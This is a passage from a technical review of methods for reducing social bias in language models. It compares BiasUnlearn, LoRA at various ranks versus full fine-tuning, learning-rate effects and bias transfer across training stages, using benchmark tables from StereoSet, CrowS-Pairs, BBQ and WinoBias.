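|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | 92.21 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.26 | 50.62 | 92.49 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | 92.26 | −1.42 |
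| Llama 3 8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | 94.08 | −0.40 |

For Llama 3 8B, the reported ICAT rose from 60.8 to 89.1 after debiasing. The SS and LMS in the same table imply about 90.5, which would be a slightly larger gain. Gender remained the least corrected type of bias in that model, at 54.7, down from 75.3.

The rival methods did worse on at least one measure. BiasEdit, which alters selected parameters directly, brought Llama 3 8B's score to 45.2 but lowered its LMS by 26 points. Training on the anti-stereotyped sentences alone brought the overall score to 55.2, but the gender score was still 69.1. That training also raised the LMS by 4.3 points, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of overfitting, since debiasing shouldn't make a model better at language.

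The comparison of BiasUnlearn with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) covers only Llama 3 8B and reports only the overall stereotype score. Supervised fine-tuning tended to stop short of 50, and DPO tended to overshoot it. These results support the claim that BiasUnlearn is easier to stop near 50, but they can't show which method does the least damage to the model's other abilities.

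The StereoSet result is less independent than it looks, because Liu and colleagues trained on the benchmark's test split (12,562 examples) and tested on its development split (4,232). According to Han and colleagues, StereoSet's designers made sure that the two splits shared no terms for social groups, so swapping them isn't cheating in itself. But both splits have the same format and cover the same four domains, so a model can learn what StereoSet items look like as well as become less biased.

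Training stopped once the score for every type of bias was within two points of 50 on a held-out set, so the procedure was designed to produce final scores near 50 on similar items. The set had only 50 items for each type, so a single item could move a score by two points.

CrowS-Pairs is a better test because different people wrote it and it divides groups differently. For example, its racial items mostly concern skin colour, whereas StereoSet's concern nationality. Llama 3 8B's scores fell from 60.3 to 49.6 on gender, 59.1 to 50.3 on race and 74.3 to 52.4 on religion. The other three models also ended within about three points of 50.

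Liu and colleagues mention only in an appendix that, for each model, they tested versions from different points in training on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The results therefore show that training on StereoSet can bring CrowS-Pairs scores close to 50 at some point, but not that any single version scored close to 50 on both.

The tests of written answers don't have this problem, because they used the same version as the StereoSet test. On BBQ, the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3 became less biased. In one question, a man and a woman interview an engineering candidate, and the model must say who was unable to ask technical questions. The original Llama chose the woman, while the debiased one said the answer couldn't be determined.

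Even after debiasing, bias was much higher on BBQ's ambiguous questions than on those with the extra passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely on stereotypes when the text gives no clear answer. This is a serious limitation because many ordinary requests are similarly ambiguous. For example, someone who asks for a story about a nurse rarely specifies the nurse's sex.

The paper also used GPT-4 to judge longer passages. The share of Llama's continuations with gender bias fell from 50 to 25 per cent, but in conversational replies it fell only from 22 to 21 per cent. In a harder test with several turns of conversation, the biased share fell from 68 to 45 per cent for gender and from 58 to 28 per cent for religion, excluding cases where the model refused to answer. These are real improvements on tasks unlike the training data, and perhaps the best evidence in the paper, but they are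 far from the near-perfect scores on StereoSet.

### BiasFreeBench and the trouble with counting answers

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares eight debiasing methods, four that train the model and four that only change the prompt. It evaluates the text models generate rather than the probabilities they assign to sentences. Because it compares training objectives and prompts, it is evidence about debiasing in general more than about LoRA.

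For one of their two tests, they took BBQ's ambiguous questions and removed the "unknown" option, so that a model had to say unprompted that a question had no answer. Their score is the percentage of responses that do not give the stereotyped answer. The table shows some of the results for three instruction-tuned models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 |
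| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 85.9 | 43.4 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 90.0 | 64.6 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both used items from StereoSet, and supervised fine-tuning barely changed answers on BBQ. BiasUnlearn also trained on StereoSet, but it improved results on BBQ. The two papers use different losses and score BBQ differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a model trained to prefer less stereotyped descriptions, such as a young female physicist, can evidently go on assuming that a wheelchair user is the unproductive person in a BBQ question.

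The task vector method trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. It was the strongest of the training methods here, but it made little difference to the two reasoning models in the study. One model's score rose from 46.8 to 49.6, and the other's fell from 50.3 to 47.3.

Prompting did better than training on average for every model that received both. This may not justify replacing training with prompting, because the score counts an anti-stereotyped guess as free of bias. A model that always named the wheelchair user as the productive one would score 100, and one that guessed at random would score about 50, roughly where Llama 3.1 started.

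A model that refused every question would also score 100, since the test leaves out the questions that have an answer. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that the design of bias benchmarks often leads models to give evasive answers that ignore the context. Llama 2 7B Chat was good at spotting biased content in BBQ, but it labelled more than 90 per cent of unbiased content as biased.

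The remedy is to include questions that do have an answer and check whether the model still gets them right. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), which studies "vacuous neutrality" in small models, does this by reporting BBQ's bias scores alongside a measure of how well the model answers the questions.

### What happens with unchanged text

Görge and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 to fine-tune three models on text with swapped gender words and, as a control, on a similar amount of the same text unchanged. They found that much earlier work lacked this control. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. "Careful swaps" are those that a language model checked for grammar and context, and HellaSwag tests whether a model chooses sensible continuations.

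| Training text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | BBQ, ambiguous gender questions (ideal 0) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Unchanged | 60.3 | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Simple swaps | 63.1 | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Careful swaps | 62.5 | 0.077 | 54.6% |

Both kinds of swapping lowered both bias scores compared with the original model, but training on the unchanged text lowered them further, so the swaps don't explain the improvement.

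The results differ between models. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 indicates no preference for stereotypes, Llama 3.2 1B scored about 61 to 62 after training on text with either kind of swap, compared with 64.4 after training on the unchanged text. On Qwen3 0.6B, both kinds of swapping moved the score further from 50 than it was before the training. Görge and colleagues report one figure for each condition and no measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

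The drop in bias scores after fine-tuning on unedited text has at least two possible explanations. The text may have contained fewer stereotypes than the pre-training text. Fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at language in general, as the drop in HellaSwag accuracy suggests, and so weakened all its preferences. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A simpler test showed that the swaps did have an effect of their own. Görge and colleagues gave the models 20 openings such as "The nurse is a", half about stereotypically female jobs and half about stereotypically male ones, and collected 100 completions of each. For the male jobs, the original Llama 3.1 8B used male words about 79 per cent of the time. Training on unchanged text left this at about 80 per cent, while training on text with the careful swaps lowered it to about 53 per cent, close to an even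 split.

For the female jobs, however, the careful swaps left female words at about 74 per cent, slightly above the original 71 per cent, whereas unchanged text had brought them down to 60 per cent. The method added sentences about women because the corpus mentioned them less often, but it did not add sentences about men in female jobs. The model therefore learned to mention women more whatever the job, which reduced the bias for electricians but slightly increased it for nurses.

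BiasUnlearn's result still stands despite this control. The method lowered the StereoSet score by 16 points with almost no loss of language ability, a much larger change than any the unchanged text produced on CrowS-Pairs, and it trains directly against stereotyped sentences. But Liu and colleagues did not run the same control, and omitting it is a serious gap when a method moves scores by only two or three points.

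### Why a score of 50 need not mean fairness

Opposite biases can cancel in a stereotype score, so a model that associates both nurses and electricians with women could score 50 on a test with one item for each. The score also ignores how strong a preference is, so a model that gives the stereotype a very slightly higher probability on every item scores 100, although a user might never notice the difference. Similarly, on BBQ, a model that guesses on every ambiguous question and picks the stereotyped answer half the time gets a perfect bias score of zero, even though all its answers are wrong.

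Debiasing can also push a model's score past 50. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, trained models to make the same predictions whichever group a prompt mentioned. TinyBERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score on the two types of bias they targeted, gender and race, went from 58.16 to 46.22, which is closer to 50 but below it.

That figure averages two scores that moved in opposite directions. On pairs where the sentence about the disadvantaged group fits a stereotype, the score fell to 43.75. On pairs where that sentence goes against a stereotype, it rose from 57.34 to 61.29. The average is closer to 50 than either score.

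Scores also changed for types of bias that the training did not target. TinyBERT's score for sexual orientation went from 47.6, close to the ideal of 50, to 65.5. In CamemBERT, a French model, the score for nationality went from 62.5 to 37.9, about as far from 50 as before. Lan and colleagues take these shifts as a sign that different biases are connected inside a model, and that reducing one can help with others. The connection is plausible, but these two cases show that reducing one bias can also do harm.

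A model can also reach the ideal stereotype score of 50 by getting worse at language. Xie and Lukasiewicz note that a random model would get a perfect score. Without its retention term, BiasUnlearn produced a model that scored 47.6, close to the ideal, but could barely tell meaningful sentences from nonsense.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested five methods and found that debiasing tends to worsen language modelling, which makes it hard to say whether a lower bias score reflects less bias or a weaker model. StereoSet partly addresses this with its language modelling score (LMS). CrowS-Pairs has no such check, so its scores need a separate test of language ability.

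Finally, the items themselves may be faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that they often lacked a clear statement of what they measured. The two continuations of the physicist item, for example, differ in sex, age and eyesight, and only one mentions race. If a model prefers the older white man with glasses, the preference might come from any of these differences, or just from people mentioning glasses more often than perfect vision.

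CrowS-Pairs avoids that problem by changing only the words for the group. But its sentences are short and stand alone, so they miss bias that depends on context or builds up over a longer text, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out.

Some associations that look like stereotypes are true. Lan and colleagues' example is that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to be in a church. If a benchmark includes such items, a model that scores exactly 50 on them has lost some knowledge of the world without becoming fairer.

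## Does a small update leave more bias behind than full fine-tuning?

The best-known study of the question, from 2024, found that full fine-tuning removes more bias than LoRA. One might expect this, because full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while a LoRA update trains less than one per cent as many parameters. Later work suggests that training settings, above all the learning rate, explain much of the difference between the two methods. But few of these later comparisons involve debiasing, so the evidence against the 2024 result is mostly indirect.

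### What a rank-one update can remove

A rank-one update can change a weight matrix in only one direction, but it can still stop a bias from affecting a layer's output if the bias reaches the layer along one direction of its input.

Call that direction v, a list of numbers with length one, and let W₀ be the layer's original matrix. The update subtracts (W₀v)vᵀ, so for any input x the layer now computes

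Wx = W₀x − (W₀v)(v·x)

where v·x measures how far x points along v. If the input is v itself, v·x is 1 and the output is zero. If the input is at right angles to v, v·x is zero and the output is the same as before. Any other input is a mixture, and the layer drops the part along v and processes the rest as usual. In LoRA's notation, B is the column −W₀v and A is the row vᵀ.

For example, take W₀ = [[2, 1], [0, 3]] and v = (1, 0). Then W₀v = (2, 0), the update subtracts [[2, 0], [0, 0]], and the new matrix is [[0, 1], [0, 3]]. Suppose the first input number is positive for occupations that people associate with women and negative for those they associate with men. "Nurse" might be represented as (5, 4) and "electrician" as (−5, 4). The original matrix turns these into (14, 12) and (−6, 12), while the new one turns both into (4, 12), so this layer's output no longer distinguishes them.

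The same formula works for a matrix of any size, and the update stays small. Tripathy and Buckmann attached a rank-one adapter with only 5,888 parameters to one layer of a 12-billion-parameter model.

One such update may not be enough in a real model, because the bias may lie along many directions. For instance, first names, job titles and hobbies may each suggest a person's sex in a different way. Making a layer ignore ten directions that each affect its output independently takes an update of rank ten.

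Other layers can also still use the direction v. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that later layers take as input. The update stops one matrix from responding to v but leaves v in that list. A developer can address this by attaching an update to every matrix. In a model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer, even rank-one updates can then block the signal in 224 places.

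The derivation shows that a suitable update exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. It also assumes that everything along v is unwanted, though the model might use the same direction to represent that a patient in a medical note is a woman.

### The 2024 evidence against low ranks

*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA at ranks from 2 to 64 with full fine-tuning on three older open models (Llama 2 7B, OPT 1.3B and GPT-2).

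In their main experiment, Das and colleagues tried to stop models from writing harmful completions. They took prompts about gender and sexual orientation from HONEST, a data set for measuring hurtful completions, and had the original model finish them. A second model, Tulu V1 7B, picked out the harmful completions and wrote five positive alternatives to each. They fine-tuned the original model on these alternatives and had Tulu judge its new completions.

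Llama 2 and OPT kept most of their harmful behaviour when fine-tuned at low ranks, whereas full fine-tuning removed most of it. OPT showed the same pattern on a version of the prompts that mentioned race.

Das and colleagues also examined how predictions formed inside the models. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. For the prompt "She should work as a", OPT with a rank-2 adapter made the same predictions as the original model, with very similar confidence. Much of the original pattern remained at rank 16.

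Finally, they used KL divergence to measure how far fine-tuning had moved Llama 2's word probabilities from those of the original model. The distance grew with rank and was much larger after full fine-tuning than after LoRA at any rank. They concluded that a model fine-tuned with low-rank updates, at the ranks developers commonly use, can fail to learn what the fine-tuning data should teach it.

A separate experiment measured the accuracy gap between positive and negative texts, not between groups of people. The models classified film reviews from IMDb and sentences from SST2, another sentiment data set. Das and colleagues removed some examples of one class to make it the minority. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points for two of the class balances they tried, labelled as in the paper.

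| Model and data | Balance | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDb | 50/50 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-2, IMDb | 25/75 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, SST2 | 50/50 | 17.4 | 19.5 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, SST2 | 25/75 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| OPT 1.3B, IMDb | 50/50 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| OPT 1.3B, IMDb | 25/75 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
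| OPT 1.3B, SST2 | 50/50 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| OPT 1.3B, SST2 | 25/75 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

For GPT-2 on IMDb, the gap clearly shrinks as the rank rises. On SST2 the trend is less regular, and even rank 64 remains well behind full fine-tuning. For OPT, rank makes little difference. Its SST2 gaps vary by less than a point within each balance, with no steady trend. Its IMDb figures are identical under both balances even though the training data differed. This may be a copying error, so those figures can't support a conclusion either way.

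### How far to trust the harmful-completion result

Only the completion experiment bears on debiasing, and it has several weaknesses. By default, Das and colleagues trained each model once, for a single epoch (one pass through the data). *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which comparing two methods with one run of each produced a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. A trend that appears in two models across several ranks is less likely to be due to chance, but chance still makes the size of the effect uncertain.

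Another problem is that Tulu both generated the training text and scored the results, so a model that copied Tulu's style more closely might have scored higher for that reason alone. Das and colleagues compared Tulu's labels with their own. Tulu recognised harmless sentences well, but it tended to flag only considerable harm and missed sentences that were offensive only in some contexts.

Distance from the original model isn't enough to show whether a small update leaves more bias behind. A large distance shows that training changed the model a lot, but the change could be towards fairness, Tulu's style or worse English. A small distance could mean that the adapter's rank was too low or that it hadn't trained for long enough.

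The most serious doubt about the comparison is that LoRA and full fine-tuning may have used the same learning rate, which could have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Das and colleagues give only one rate for the completion task, 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### A broader comparison that found no consistent penalty

In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by first checking that LoRA could match full fine-tuning's overall performance on each task, which sometimes took a higher rank. They then compared how the two methods treated different groups. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two image classifiers, and repeated the classification experiments with five random seeds.

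"On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models" found no consistent pattern of LoRA making models less fair. In one task, models had to detect hate speech against different religious groups. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly for all the groups, and which one looked slightly fairer could change with the model.

With ViT-Base, a small image classifier, however, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at guessing the ages of Black people, and its errors in classifying gender were spread less evenly across races. Both differences disappeared when Ding and colleagues switched to a stronger classifier. This suggests that the quality of the original model affects the outcome, not just the small size of the update.

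The most relevant experiment for stereotypes tested translation from Turkish into English. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the English translation has to supply the gender. Models trained on balanced translations used both genders about equally, whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Both methods also taught models to follow stereotypes when the training translations did, although Llama 2 followed them less with LoRA.

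Ding and colleagues varied the adapter's rank from 1 to 4,096 in the translation task. Fairness hardly changed once the rank was high enough for good translations. At lower ranks, the adapter had not learned the task properly, so a difference in fairness would be hard to attribute to bias.

They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on 50,000 restaurant and shop reviews chosen to be gender-neutral, then asked it yes-or-no questions about the reviewers' sex. After full fine-tuning it preferred "Yes" for over 99 per cent of the reviews, and after LoRA it preferred "No" for 99 per cent. These preferences stayed the same when the researchers reversed the meaning of the question, so the models were favouring a word rather than a gender. Someone who tested only one wording could have concluded that the two methods produced opposite gender biases.

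Ding and colleagues don't directly refute Das and colleagues, because they avoided training tasks that teach fairness. Their results suggest that LoRA doesn't usually make a model less fair while the model learns something else. Those results don't settle whether LoRA removes an existing bias as well as full fine-tuning does, though the balanced translations come closest to testing this.

Xie and Lukasiewicz did aim at debiasing, and in their experiments adapter layers beat full fine-tuning on GPT-2. But they did not test LoRA, and the damage from their full fine-tuning suggests that its settings may have been at fault.

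### How undertraining can look like a limit of rank

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the trained numbers, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, varied the rate separately for each method. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Early evidence suggested a ratio closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps.

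The ratio is higher in short runs partly because LoRA starts with B at zero, so the update grows slowly at first. A short run may end before LoRA catches up with full fine-tuning.

In the earlier example, an update of −3 cancels the weight that links "nurse" to "she". With a learning rate ten times too low, the adapter might reach only −0.3 by the end of training, so the model would still write "she" nearly as often as before. A bias score couldn't distinguish this case from one where the adapter was incapable of making the change.

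*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect of the learning rate can be. Lee and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on mathematics using LoRA at a high rank of 128. The model solved 10.8 per cent of the test problems at a learning rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, 13.2 per cent at 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 20.5 per cent at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. Das and colleagues used a rate between the two lower ones, so even an adapter with plenty of capacity can do badly at a rate like theirs. Lee and colleagues also found that 46 of 64 earlier papers on LoRA methods reported results at a fixed learning rate.

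The large batch size may have made matters worse. Das and colleagues used batches of 256 examples on the completion task. At that size, a hypothetical training set of 5,000 sentences would give the adapter only about 20 updates per epoch. Lee and colleagues found that larger batches need higher learning rates, and Thinking Machines found that large batches can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, regardless of LoRA's rank.

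A low learning rate explains why LoRA as a whole might do worse than full fine-tuning, but not why rank 2 would do worse than rank 64. The constant by which LoRA multiplies BA may explain the difference between ranks. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) showed that the effect of rank depends on whether this multiplier stays the same or shrinks as the rank rises.

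The product BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces. With a fixed multiplier, a higher rank adds more pieces of similar size, so at a given learning rate each step changes the whole update more. Chen and colleagues derived that the best learning rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, and their experiments broadly agreed. By this rule, the best learning rate for rank 2 is about 5.7 (√32) times the best for rank 64. If all the adapters share one low learning rate, the rank-2 adapter is the most undertrained and stays closest to the original model, which is the pattern Das and colleagues reported.

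If the multiplier is instead proportional to 1/r, as in the original LoRA paper, the best learning rate hardly depends on rank. Thinking Machines used this scaling and found that adapters of every rank learned at the same speed early in training. With this scaling, a shared low learning rate would slow all of them about equally, so a difference between ranks would need another explanation.

Undertraining is a plausible explanation for the result from Das and colleagues, but it isn't established because they don't state their multiplier. Their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ doesn't settle the question, since LoRA did best at that same rate in one of the experiments by Alderete and colleagues, but with a multiplier of 16. The GPT-2 classification results also fit the undertraining explanation less well, because GPT-2 trained for five epochs and still showed an effect of rank, whereas OPT trained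 for one and showed almost none. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning would show how much of the effect remained.

### When a low rank does run out of room

An adapter's rank can be too low to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that adapters of low and medium rank kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, with higher ranks keeping up for longer. They attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity to store information from the training data. LoRA also did worse when they attached it only to the attention layers, even when they raised the rank to make up the number of parameters. This is a reason to be cautious about debiasing experiments that adapt only those layers, as Ranaldi and colleagues' did.

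A rough calculation suggests that most debiasing data sets are too small to fill an adapter's capacity. According to Thinking Machines, earlier work found that a network can store about two bits of information per parameter. A rank-one adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million bits. Liu and colleagues trained BiasUnlearn on 12,562 StereoSet examples. If each example has 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and each token takes about one bit to store, memorising all the examples would take around 250,000 bits, or 4 per cent of the adapter's capacity.

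This estimate is limited because the figure of two bits comes from very long training on artificial data, and because an adapter with enough capacity may still learn slowly. Removing a stereotype from every task a model can perform may also take much more information than a few thousand sentences contain. But full fine-tuning on the same sentences would face the same problem, since the shortfall would be in the training data.

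### Comparisons with tuned learning rates

*BA-DPO* offers the most direct evidence about the learning rate when the goal is to remove a bias. The method adjusts preference training so that the model learns less of a bias in the preference data. It has no connection with BA-LoRA. In a test on a model with half a billion parameters, *BA-DPO* (2026) reports two measures of how much of the bias the method removed:

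| Training | Learning rate | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% and 79% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 93% and 84% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72% and 55% |

LoRA removed slightly more of the bias than full fine-tuning when its learning rate was ten times as high, but clearly less when it was forty times as high. A learning rate that is too high can therefore also make LoRA look worse at debiasing than it is. The LoRA results come from one random seed and one rank, and the bias came from the preference data instead of pre-training. They show that a low-rank update can match full fine-tuning at this kind of correction, but not that it always will.

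The October 2026 comparison by Alderete and colleagues accounts for random variation more carefully, but its task is less closely related to social bias. They trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for most settings. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, so they already followed the rule of ten.

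At these preset rates, full fine-tuning was ahead by 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points whenever the models learned from the label alone. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on the encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate. When the researchers repeated the comparison at those rates, LoRA scored 84.4 per cent and full fine-tuning 84.1 per cent, close enough to count as equal by a standard they had set in advance.

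LoRA's preset rate had therefore been too high, the opposite of the suspected error in the 2024 study. Full fine-tuning was less sensitive to the rate, so a bad choice did it little harm. This may be a practical advantage for developers who don't have time to search for a good rate.

The researchers did not repeat the learning-rate search on the decoder, the type of model behind chatbots, so the learning rate may or may not explain its gap of nearly three points between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The gap closed when the decoder also learned to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict, with LoRA reaching 82.7 per cent and full fine-tuning 82.6 per cent. Training on a meaningless sentence of the same length brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the content of the added text.

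LoRA and full fine-tuning could also differ more on other tests than on the main one. At the preset rates, the decoder that generated only a verdict wrongly flagged 66 per cent of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts after LoRA, compared with 46 per cent after full fine-tuning. Among the models that also learned to give reasons, the figures were 29 per cent after LoRA and 34 per cent after full fine-tuning. Neither method is reliably better on unfamiliar prompts, and a debiasing comparison that uses only one benchmark could miss differences of this size.

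### Trimming a full update

Another way to get a low-rank update is to fine-tune the whole model and then discard part of the change. Sun and Troitskii (*Shortcuts in the Tail*, 2026) subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and applied singular value decomposition to each matrix of changes. They kept only the strongest components and added these back to the original weights, without further training.

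Sun and Troitskii wanted to reduce a model's reliance on spurious cues, features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, mentions of certain identity groups often occur in toxic comments, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. They measured the difference in accuracy between examples where the cue helps and examples where it misleads.

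Keeping 5 to 20 per cent of the components reduced this gap by 23 to 68 per cent across all 12 combinations of model and data set tested. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping randomly chosen components, or only the weakest, didn't work as well, so the benefit doesn't come from low rank in general.

LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 did not produce the same benefit. Some low-rank adapters had smaller gaps than full fine-tuning, but only because they had not learned the task as well. Sun and Troitskii suggest that unrestricted training puts the main task into the strongest components and weaker cues into the rest, whereas LoRA has to fit both into the same few directions. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only how removing components affects accuracy. If they are right, two updates of equal rank can carry quite different amounts of bias.

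The cues were sometimes spread across several parts of the model. Trimming only the later layers achieved much of the reduction on CivilComments in the smallest model, but trimming any single group of layers did not in the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. This fits the worry that a rank-one change in one layer often won't be enough.

The unwanted signal can be in the strongest components rather than the weakest. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that it occupies the strongest directions under assumptions including that the signal is concentrated in a few directions, while what the model should learn is spread over many. In that case, keeping only the strongest components would preserve the unwanted signal and discard much of the useful learning.

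Trimming also addresses a different problem from inherited bias. Sun and Troitskii removed cues that the models had picked up during fine-tuning, so moving the weights back towards the original model could help. An inherited stereotype is already in the original weights, so trimming a debiasing update could discard part of the correction.

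## Do bias and debiasing carry over from one stage of training to the next?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into the tasks it learns later and cause harm there. If the hypothesis is true, a developer who debiased one base model would help everyone who later adapted it. Otherwise, each adapted model would need its own correction.

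Later stages of training may undo a small debiasing update even when the stereotype it targets lasts through every stage, so researchers need to test separately whether bias carries over and whether debiasing does.

### Debiasing that made little difference

Steed and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model from the same family as BERT, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For a second task, they trained it to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

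Before fine-tuning the model on the occupation task, researchers measured how strongly it associated each occupation with "she" or "he". They then subtracted the gender-related directions from the model's word vectors. This weakened the association as intended, but the fine-tuned classifier hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

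They also trained a version of RoBERTa from random weights, so it had no bias to inherit. It was less accurate than the pre-trained model (80 per cent against 86), but its gaps between women and men across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with the pre-trained model's, so it must have learned them from the biographies. In a regression, the share of women in each occupation's biographies explained the final gaps much better than the model's earlier associations did.

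The toxicity task gave a different result for pre-training. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain identity groups from the training data, the model that started from random weights lost its usual pattern of bias, but the pre-trained one kept it. That model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect it learned this from how people use the word on the web.

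Either pre-training or the task data alone therefore seems to have been enough to produce the bias in this task, which would explain why correcting only one of them achieved so little. So the paper's best-known result, that debiasing before fine-tuning failed, is compatible with bias carrying over from pre-training.

### Debiasing that partly carried over

The main opposing evidence comes from Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They also used RoBERTa, but debiased it while it learned a first task. For hate speech, they penalised the model whenever removing a group word such as "Muslim" would have changed its prediction. They then discarded the part of the model that produced the final labels and fine-tuned the rest on a second data set without further debiasing.

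The table shows how unevenly the final models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about different groups. The score adds up how far each group's error rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better. The two data sets come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

| First data → second data | No first task | First task, no debiasing | First task with debiasing | Debiasing on the second task only |
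|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → more Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The debiasing clearly carried over when both tasks used posts from Gab. When the second task used different data, most of the improvement came from training on a first task, with or without debiasing, and the extra gain from debiasing was within the variation between runs. In all three cases, debiasing on the second task worked much better than debiasing on the first.

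For gender, debiasing carried over to some extent from one task to the next. One model was debiased while learning to identify occupations, then trained to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Its gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a model trained on both tasks without debiasing. A model that skipped the occupation task had a gap of only 8.0, so training on that task first made the final model more biased, even with debiasing.

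### How much of the dispute is about measurement

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues trained against nearly the same error that they later measured, on a similar task. Steed and colleagues changed general associations between words and then measured errors in a classifier. A correction that works in the first kind of test can easily fail in the second.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, applied three debiasing methods separately to each of seven models related to BERT, which gave them 28 models including the originals. Debiasing lowered all three of their bias scores based on word probabilities. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were generally less biased than the originals at judging whether sentences were similar, but more biased at identifying occupations and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

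The researchers then ranked the models from least to most biased on each measure. After fine-tuning, the rank correlations between the probability scores and the task scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With agreement this weak, a failure to find bias transfer might mean that the bias did not transfer or that the two tests measured different things.

### One measure for both stages

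Sivakumar and colleagues avoided the problem by using a single measure throughout. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. These models predict the next word, whereas the models in the older studies fill in missing words.

Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain a pronoun. Half the sentences are ambiguous, and in the other half the pronoun can refer to only one of the two people. They measured selection bias, the difference in how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. To score a whole model, they averaged the absolute difference over 40 occupations.

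They first measured bias in the probabilities each model gave to occupations as the next words. Then they posed the same task as a multiple-choice question, with or without a few worked examples. Across occupations, the two measures of bias correlated at 0.94 or more in every model.

On BBQ-lite, a shorter version of BBQ, the pattern was much less stable for some groups than for others, with correlations of at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.42 for nationality.

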